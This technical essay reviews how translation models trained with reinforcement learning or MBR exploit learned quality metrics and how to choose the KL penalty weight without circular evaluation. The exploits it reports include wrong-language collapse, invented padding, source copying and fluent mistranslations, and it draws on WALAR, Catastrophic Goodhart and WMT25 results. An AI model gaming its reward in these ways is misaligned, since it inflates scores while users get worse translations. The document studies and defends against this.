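The word-alignment score measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. An embedding model represents each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, and two words count as a pair if they are similar enough in both directions. Precision (P) is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, and recall (R) is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source. The score is their F1, 2PR/(P + R), so added words lower it by reducing precision, and missing words lower it by reducing recall.

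Suppose a source and its translation have 20 words each, with 18 aligned word pairs. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Adding ten invented words to the translation lowers precision to 0.60 and F1 to 0.72, which reduces the reward by 3.6 points. If the starting model made similar additions 1% of the time, the KL penalty for always making them would be 0.046 points. The alignment term's penalty is nearly 80 times as large because the term measures the error directly.

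A model can also exploit word alignment by copying source words, since each copy matches the original perfectly. Liu and colleagues found that this could produce mixed-language translations, which GlotLID alone often missed. They therefore also use MaskLID to find and remove passages in a different language before checking the language and the alignment.

The table shows the effect of each addition. "Out of" and "into" refer to the seven representative languages, and wrong-language outputs receive the minimum xCOMET score.

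| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per output | spBLEU, out of | spBLEU, into | xCOMET, out of | xCOMET, into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 | 65.73 | 69.46 |
| QE | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 | 70.84 | 72.95 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 | 70.25 | 72.43 |

The language check stopped the collapse, but spBLEU still fell by 3 to 5 points below the starting model while xCOMET rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to added content. A developer tracking only xCOMET and average length would have missed the problem, because the outputs also became slightly closer in length to the reference translations. The starting model's average of 83 tokens was already too high, perhaps because of a few very long repetitions. A KL penalty would have tended to preserve that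 fault.

Adding word alignment raised spBLEU above the starting model's level and cut the average length to 65 tokens, but lowered xCOMET by about half a point. Liu and colleagues chose the alignment term's weight by trying six values on a separate validation set. MetricX scores closer to zero are better.

| Alignment weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
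| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

They chose a weight of 20 because it had the highest spBLEU. A weight of 5 achieves about 80% of the spBLEU gain and has the best xCOMET score, so it looks at least as good. The sharp drop at a weight of 25 may mean that the model had started to exploit the alignment term, since word-for-word translations align well even when they are wrong. For example, "with announcement" probably aligns better with the German "mit Ansage" than the correct "predictably" does.

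People compared WALAR's translations with the starting model's in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR in 42% of cases, rated 34% as ties, and preferred the starting model in the remaining 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence that the complete method improved translation, but people did not rate the version without word alignment, so the evidence that this term helps comes only from automatic metrics.

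The repaired reward also worked without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and fine-tuned LLaMAX on those translations. Average spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 18.82, compared with 19.49 for reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning has no KL term, so the reward itself evidently provided much of the protection, although a model has less opportunity to collapse in one round than in repeated rounds.

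The language check gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all eight samples are in the wrong language, because they all score −25. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by training only on directions where the starting model scored between 1 and 20 on spBLEU. Users can switch each check on or off separately in the code repository, LeiLiLab's *WALAR*, so repeating the comparison at several betas would be fairly simple.

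Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, found a similar failure when they rewarded a small Llama model for both BLEURT and readability. In English-to-Chinese translation, GRPO increased the share of outputs not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, a change that can take as little as 0.75 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced the share to 1.2%. It also raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the starting model from 33.2% to 71.5%.

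The readability score varied more than BLEURT within each group, so it dominated the combined reward. Normalizing the two scores separately cut non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%, even without a language rule. Ichihara and colleagues include a KL term in their objective but do not report its weight, so this case is weaker evidence about the penalty than WALAR is.

### When rare scores are extremely high

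Exploits that incur little penalty are common in the starting model's outputs. In theory, a KL penalty can also let through extremely rare outputs if their scores are high enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the metric score as true quality plus an error, and study heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function.

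They prove that with such a metric, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by occasionally producing an extremely overrated output. If it produces that output a fraction α of the time, and the output's starting probability q is much smaller than α, the divergence is about α ln(α/q).

Suppose that before training, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A trained model could produce errors above t with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points to the average score. At t = 1,000, training raises the probability of such errors from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, their probability after training is 0.01%, and the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats, though the added score is still at least about 10 points. With an exponential tail, where the initial probability is e^(−t), the divergence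 would be near 10 nats in both cases.

True quality does not improve in the same way if it is not heavy-tailed, because a model with almost no KL divergence from the starting model must then have almost the same average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The shared formula also does not apply here, because the constant Z is infinite at every beta and no ideal trained model exists.

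This result does not apply to bounded metrics. If scores span a range R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in the average score to R √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.0024 nats can raise a metric that runs from 0 to 1 by at most 0.035, and MetricX by at most 0.87. COMET-22 scores normally stay between about 0 and 1, so their gain is not unbounded either. COMET-QE-DA, which gave the padded whisky translation 5.60, has no such fixed scale. A developer can clip its scores at the level of an excellent translation and lose little, since no translation needs to score higher.

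GRPO also limits the effect, because a normalized advantage in a group of eight can't exceed about 2.6. The theorem proves only that such models exist. Training would have to sample the overrated output before reinforcing it, which is unlikely if the output's starting probability is one in a billion.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two chat reward models they examined. They also searched directly for high-reward token sequences, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty easily discourages this kind of exploit. They did not test translation metrics.

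A metric can still be unsafe when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they acknowledge that real errors seem to violate independence. In one of their examples, the metric is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre outputs, so selecting for ever higher scores selects mediocre outputs that the metric overrates. They say the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way it stops improving. WALAR's wrong-language outputs fit this pattern, because MetricX overrated a particular kind of bad output.

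*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has increased by a very large factor. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π₀ over the trained model's outputs. The table compares it with KL on the two heavy-tailed examples and on the wrong-language shift in the QE-only run.

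| Behavior | Starting share | Trained share | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| Errors above 100,000 | One in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Rényi divergence heavily penalizes rare, extreme exploits. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial token sequences, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order versions kept the optimized reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL did. But for the wrong-language shift, the order-2 divergence is only 0.3 nats higher than KL, so switching to it at a beta of 0.01 would add 0.003 points to the penalty.

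## Choosing the weight without letting the metric judge itself

A beta of 0.01 was far too small for the QE-only run in *Mending the Holes*. Finding a better value means training at several weights and comparing the results, and the easiest measure is the metric already in the training code. Choosing by that metric is circular, because the weight that lets the model exploit it most will tend to score best.

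For an ideally trained model, this follows from the shared formula. With λ = 1/β, the average metric score of π* changes with λ at the rate

d/dλ E[r] = E[r²] − E[r]²

The right-hand side is the variance of the score under π*, which is never negative. Weakening the penalty therefore never lowers the average score, so a developer who compares weights by that score will choose the smallest beta tested.

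Reranking behaves the same way. Suppose y wins at λ and y′ wins at a larger value, λ′. Each has the higher total at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

(λ′ − λ)(r(y′) − r(y)) ≥ 0

The winner's metric score can therefore never fall as lambda rises, however bad the translation is. In real training, however, the optimized score on new sentences can drop when a model overfits. Training stopped working at the peak of that score, but the translations may have begun to get worse long before then.

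### Three forms of circularity

The most obvious form of circular evaluation is choosing the weight with the same metric that supplied the reward. Switching to another metric helps only if the two make different mistakes. COMETKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL are both from Unbabel and build on the same pretrained encoder, XLM-R XXL. COMET-22 is also a weak check on a COMETKiwi reward because the two share a developer and most of their training ratings. MetricX is from Google and builds on mT5, but it was trained on many of the same WMT ratings as the Unbabel metrics.

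Choosing the weight with a related metric leads to a milder version of the same mistake. In this invented example, the related metric's score is inflated 30% as much as the optimized metric's.

| Penalty | True gain in quality | Inflation | Optimized metric | Related metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| Weak | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
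| Very weak | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The medium penalty gives the best quality. The optimized metric is highest with the very weak penalty, which doesn't improve quality at all. The related metric is highest with the weak penalty, so choosing beta by it avoids that failure but still gives too small a value.

The third form comes from the test sentences and can occur with any metric. If a developer chooses a weight on a test set and then reports the score on that set, the score will tend to be too high because the choice partly reflects luck. Suppose five weights are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the highest-scoring of the five will look 0.35 points better than it is. Saving ten checkpoints from each run gives 50 models to choose from, and the average overestimate rises to 0.67 points. The real figures are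 usually smaller because errors measured on the same sentences are partly correlated.

### One sweep, three different answers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, aimed to make a model's ordinary beam search output as good as MBR output. For their beta sweep, they sampled eight translations of each Chinese sentence from BLOOMZ-mt, ranked them by their average BLEURT similarity to the other samples, and trained the model with DPO on pairs from this ranking. The training sentences came from WMT20, and the scores below are for the WMT21 Chinese-to-English test set.

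| Beta | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

A developer choosing by BLEURT would choose a weight of 0.3, where COMET is 3.5 points and BLEU 4.6 points below the starting model. COMET and BLEU are both highest at 0.9. Choosing the highest BLEURT score with no loss on the other two metrics gives 0.7, the value used for most of the paper's main results. But BLEU at 0.7 only equals the starting model's score, and if it had been a tenth of a point lower, this rule would have given 0.9.

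The best beta may also lie outside the sweep. COMET and BLEU were still rising at 0.9, the largest value tested, and the best value in the later Chinese-English experiment by Chen and colleagues was 1.2.

Yang and colleagues use BLEURT as their main measure of quality and BLEU as a safety check. They had no human ratings of their own, but note that in earlier work people preferred translations selected by MBR with BLEURT. Those ratings are weak support for a small beta, because DPO can change what the model writes, whereas MBR only selects from it. At small betas, Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive outputs that COMET and BLEU penalized heavily.

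The paper describes no development set for choosing beta. It uses WMT18 data to fine-tune one of its base models before DPO and to plot reward margins for a model trained with a beta of 0.7, but it doesn't compare betas on those data. It also uses BLEURT scores on WMT21 to compare methods of selecting pairs. The test set was therefore part of the tuning, although the damage seems small. The main BLOOMZ-mt model gained 3.6 points of BLEURT and 1.7 of COMET on WMT21, compared with 4.2 and 2.4 on WMT22, which played no part in the sweep. Reusing test sentences for tuning matters less when there are few settings to choose from and the differences between them are large.

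A weight that works for one language pair can fail on another. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a French-to-English model on human translations and then applied DPO. The model began writing too much, and its BLEU score fell from 44.2 to 27.3. COMET fell from 86.6 to 83.4, but BLEURT fell only from 76.9 to 76.4. It is unclear from the paper whether this run also used a beta of 0.7.

### How inflation spreads to other metrics

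COMET exposed the failures in that sweep even though it is related to BLEURT, probably because repetition is an obvious defect. Subtler errors are harder to catch. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, influences both a system's output and its evaluation.

They translated the WMT23 English-to-Chinese test set with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized for translation. They compared a greedy decoding baseline, which takes the most probable token at every step, with MBR decoding over 20 candidates. Lower MetricX scores are better.

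| Method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all improved under both versions of MBR, while chrF fell by about 4 points. BLEURT and COMET each fell slightly when the other guided the selection, but both rose in the other three language directions. Nobody rated these translations, so the table alone can't show how much of the improvement was real.

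When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a larger one, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. Under MBR with COMET, the two metrics disagreed on about a third of sentences, and in most of the additional disagreements COMET rose while chrF fell. MBR with BLEURT also raised COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly. COMET and BLEURT had a correlation of 0.75 on individual translations. In WMT24 data, COMET's scores were similarly inflated relative to human ratings.

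Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, provide stronger evidence because they had people judge the output. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to select one. Raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged all versions of a given passage.

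Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English and MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam, even though other neural metrics had rated those translations significantly better. The table shows the average automatic scores for MetricX-QE across 14 language pairs.

| Metric | Greedy decoding | Selected by MetricX-QE | Change |
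|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | Better |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | Better |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | Better |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 77.5 | 77.6 | Better |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | Worse |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | Worse |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | Worse |

COMET-22 and BLEURT correctly indicated a problem here, but they don't always. Selecting translations with COMET-22 raised BLEURT from 77.3 to 78.1. Raters judged those translations in seven combinations of language pair and text type, and they found more errors than in greedy translations in four combinations and fewer in three.

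Selecting translations with a single metric often improved fluency but worsened accuracy. In Chinese-to-English user reviews, selecting with MetricX reduced the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller had said that an item had not shipped yet, but in the translation selected by both MetricX and xCOMET-XXL, the seller said it was out of stock. COMETKiwi-XXL shares an encoder with xCOMET-XXL but scored this translation below the greedy one, so a shared encoder makes metrics more likely to make the same mistakes but does not guarantee that they will.

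Kovacs and colleagues also ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. A version that combined MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and several overlap metrics was significantly better than greedy decoding in the human evaluation. This is good evidence for using several metrics as the reward. But each metric added to the reward leaves one fewer for choosing the weight, so a developer should set at least one aside from the start.

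Both studies mainly concern selection from a pool. Pombal and colleagues expect weaker interference when the metric acts through training, but they did not test preference training. In their experiments with filtered training data, most metrics showed an improvement from filtering, though each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that metric.

### Systems tuned to metrics at WMT

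This kind of inflation has also appeared in finished systems at the WMT competitions. Pombal and colleagues report that in 2024, Tower-v2, which used MBR decoding with COMET, ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation.

They used the 2024 ratings to test whether a different metric would have ranked Tower-v2 more accurately. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is how closely a metric agrees with human judges on which of two systems is better and how clear the difference is. COMET, the metric Tower-v2 had optimized, scored 0.828. The other learned metrics were no better, with MetricX at 0.822 and xCOMET at 0.820. Although chrF is independent of the reward, it was much less accurate, at 0.596.

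Pombal and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the scores of other metrics, the score COMET would have given without interference. It reached 0.828 overall and 0.685 among strong systems, compared with COMET's 0.678 among strong systems. A variant using only reference-based metrics reached 0.866, but it was the best of 30 configurations scored on the same data, so part of its advantage may be luck.

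In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organizers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) averaged scores from COMETKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL, MetricX and two language models given a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. They warned that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

Before the human results came out, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system trained by GRPO on xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA scores, ranked first in every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the human evaluation it tied for first place in only two of 16 language pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean.

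It was still the best system in the size-limited category for 10 language pairs, so training on metrics had not ruined it. The organizers suggest that its rewards may explain the drop in rank, but without a version trained on other rewards, nobody can say how much of the drop those rewards caused.

English to Egyptian Arabic was the extreme case. Each GEMBA column in the table names the language model that did the scoring.

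| System | COMETKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX | GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | GEMBA, Command A | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 73.9 | 80.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |

The three trained metrics favored the two systems that people considered almost worthless. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that a QE model is likely to miss if it isn't given the target language. Averaging the metrics could not help because all three had the same weakness.

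Under its new rules for this year's competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all systems except obviously broken ones, and to release no preliminary automatic ranking. Many language pairs would also have no human reference translation. Under the metrics task rules (WMT, 2026), any references will be machine translations that people have post-edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. Such references make a reference-based metric less independent, since they may share the tendencies of the systems under test.

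### Language models as judges

One clear advantage of a language model judge over most trained metrics is that its prompt can name the target language. GPT-4.1 scored Gemini and itself well above the two failed Arabic systems. But it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a respectable 75, and Command A gave Algharb its highest score. For English to Czech, both judges ranked Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as people did, while all three trained metrics reversed the order.

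Optimizing toward a judge removes much of this advantage. Pombal and colleagues tested MBR decoding for Chinese-to-English translation with two language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and improved InstructScore from −6.07 to −5.99, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore also raised the Prometheus score and lowered COMET and chrF. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence when one of them was used as the reward.

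Changing the model behind the prompt may not be enough either. Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward used GEMBA with DeepSeek V3, and WMT25 used GEMBA-ESA with two other models. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language models favor text from their own family. A judge is more useful for choosing beta if it comes from a different family than both the translation model and the reward, uses a different prompt from the reward's, and did not write any of the training translations.

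### A procedure for choosing the weight

These results suggest a procedure, although the order and the thresholds are matters of judgment. The developer should first record whether the reward is raw or normalized, whether the KL term sums or averages over tokens, and which KL estimate the code uses. The chosen weight means little without these details, and finding them takes only an hour or two of reading code.

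The spread of the reward then gives a sensible range for beta. Suppose COMET scores for samples of the same sentence have a standard deviation of 0.036. With raw scores, a beta of 0.036 lets a one-standard-deviation lead offset one nat of divergence. Betas of 0.12, 0.036, 0.012, 0.0036 and 0.0012 let it offset 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 nats. With GRPO's normalized scores, the corresponding betas are about 3.3, 1, 0.33, 0.1 and 0.033. This scaling doesn't apply to DPO, whose beta isn't in metric units, but 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 are reasonable first values for translation.

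A logarithmic scale covers this range in few runs, whereas Yang and colleagues' five evenly spaced values covered only a factor of nine. If the best result falls at either end, the sweep should continue in that direction. In training, the sweep takes more compute than any other step because every weight needs its own run, and ideally a second with another random seed. In reranking, it takes almost no compute because the developer can reuse the same candidates and scores.

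For each weight, the developer records the KL divergence and the rates of wrong-language text, copying, repetition, duplicate outputs and abnormal length. The outputs should come from the decoding method that users will get. A thousand translations are enough for a first check, but even if none has a defect, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Scoring the outputs under the starting model takes one extra pass.

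The developer then discards any weight whose model exceeds a limit set before the sweep, such as a wrong-language rate half a percentage point above the starting model's. The limit should be relative because detectors make mistakes. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues found that a detector often labeled Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian, but recognized the same text as Serbian after they converted it to Cyrillic. KL divergence works better as a reason to inspect the outputs than as a limit, because some of the DPO models that got worse had moved only a short distance from the starting model.

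A practitioner can choose among the remaining weights by using a held-out metric on development data. This metric should have a different developer and encoder from the reward, and it must not have been used to filter the training data. For a COMETKiwi reward, reference-based MetricX is a reasonable choice. COMET-22 would suit a MetricX reward, but BLEURT would not, because Google developed both BLEURT and MetricX. A large drop in chrF is a reason to read the outputs, but it isn't enough by itself to rule out a weight, because good paraphrases also lower chrF.

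If several weights score about the same, the largest beta is the safest choice, because selecting with a related metric tends to give too weak a penalty. In Yang and colleagues' sweep, this would mean choosing 0.9 and then testing larger values. Scoring takes little compute, but a reference-based metric needs good reference translations for the development set.

People then compare two or three finalists with the starting model. Fernandes and colleagues similarly had translators judge a reranker they had tuned on COMET. The finalists should include a more cautious weight than the one that scores highest on the metric, so that raters can reject the highest-scoring one. Each rater should see all the versions of a passage without knowing which is which. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) is about rating several translations at once.

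Human rating takes a moderate amount of time. WMT25 raters took 23 to 101 seconds per segment, depending on the language pair, for segments that were typically about 100 words long. At 90 seconds each, rating three versions of 200 segments takes 15 hours, or 30 hours if two raters score every version. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 15 points per segment, 200 segments are enough to reliably detect an average difference of about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

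Models trained with similar betas will often produce identical translations, which can't show which model is better. WMT25 saved effort by choosing the sources whose translations varied most. A developer can do the same, but also needs a random sample to estimate average quality.

The last step is to test the chosen model once on sentences that were not in the training data or the sweep. They should preferably also be newer than the ratings used to train the metrics. The test takes little computation, but new source texts and translations cost money, and the set can be used only once. If the developer changes beta after a disappointing result, those sentences have become development data and the next model needs another test set.

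### The circularity that remains

Choosing the weight with a held-out metric also optimizes that metric slightly. A choice among six weights can give the model at most 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information about the metric. One round of RAFT chooses among eight candidates for each of 1,024 sentences, which can give it up to 3,072 bits. A held-out metric can therefore stay useful through one sweep, but a team that consults it for every change to the reward, the data and the learning rate will gradually tune the system to it.

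Limiting the number of choices doesn't remove a bias that the two metrics share. If MetricX and COMETKiwi both overrate fluent mistranslations because the WMT ratings contain few of them, even one choice is enough to favor too small a beta. The human comparison is the main protection against this, but it has weaknesses too. At WMT25, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. Some raters of Serbian marked every word as an error when a translation used the Latin script. Clear instructions and a second rater reduce such problems, and reading the passages where human ratings and the held-out metric's scores differ most can show which is wrong.
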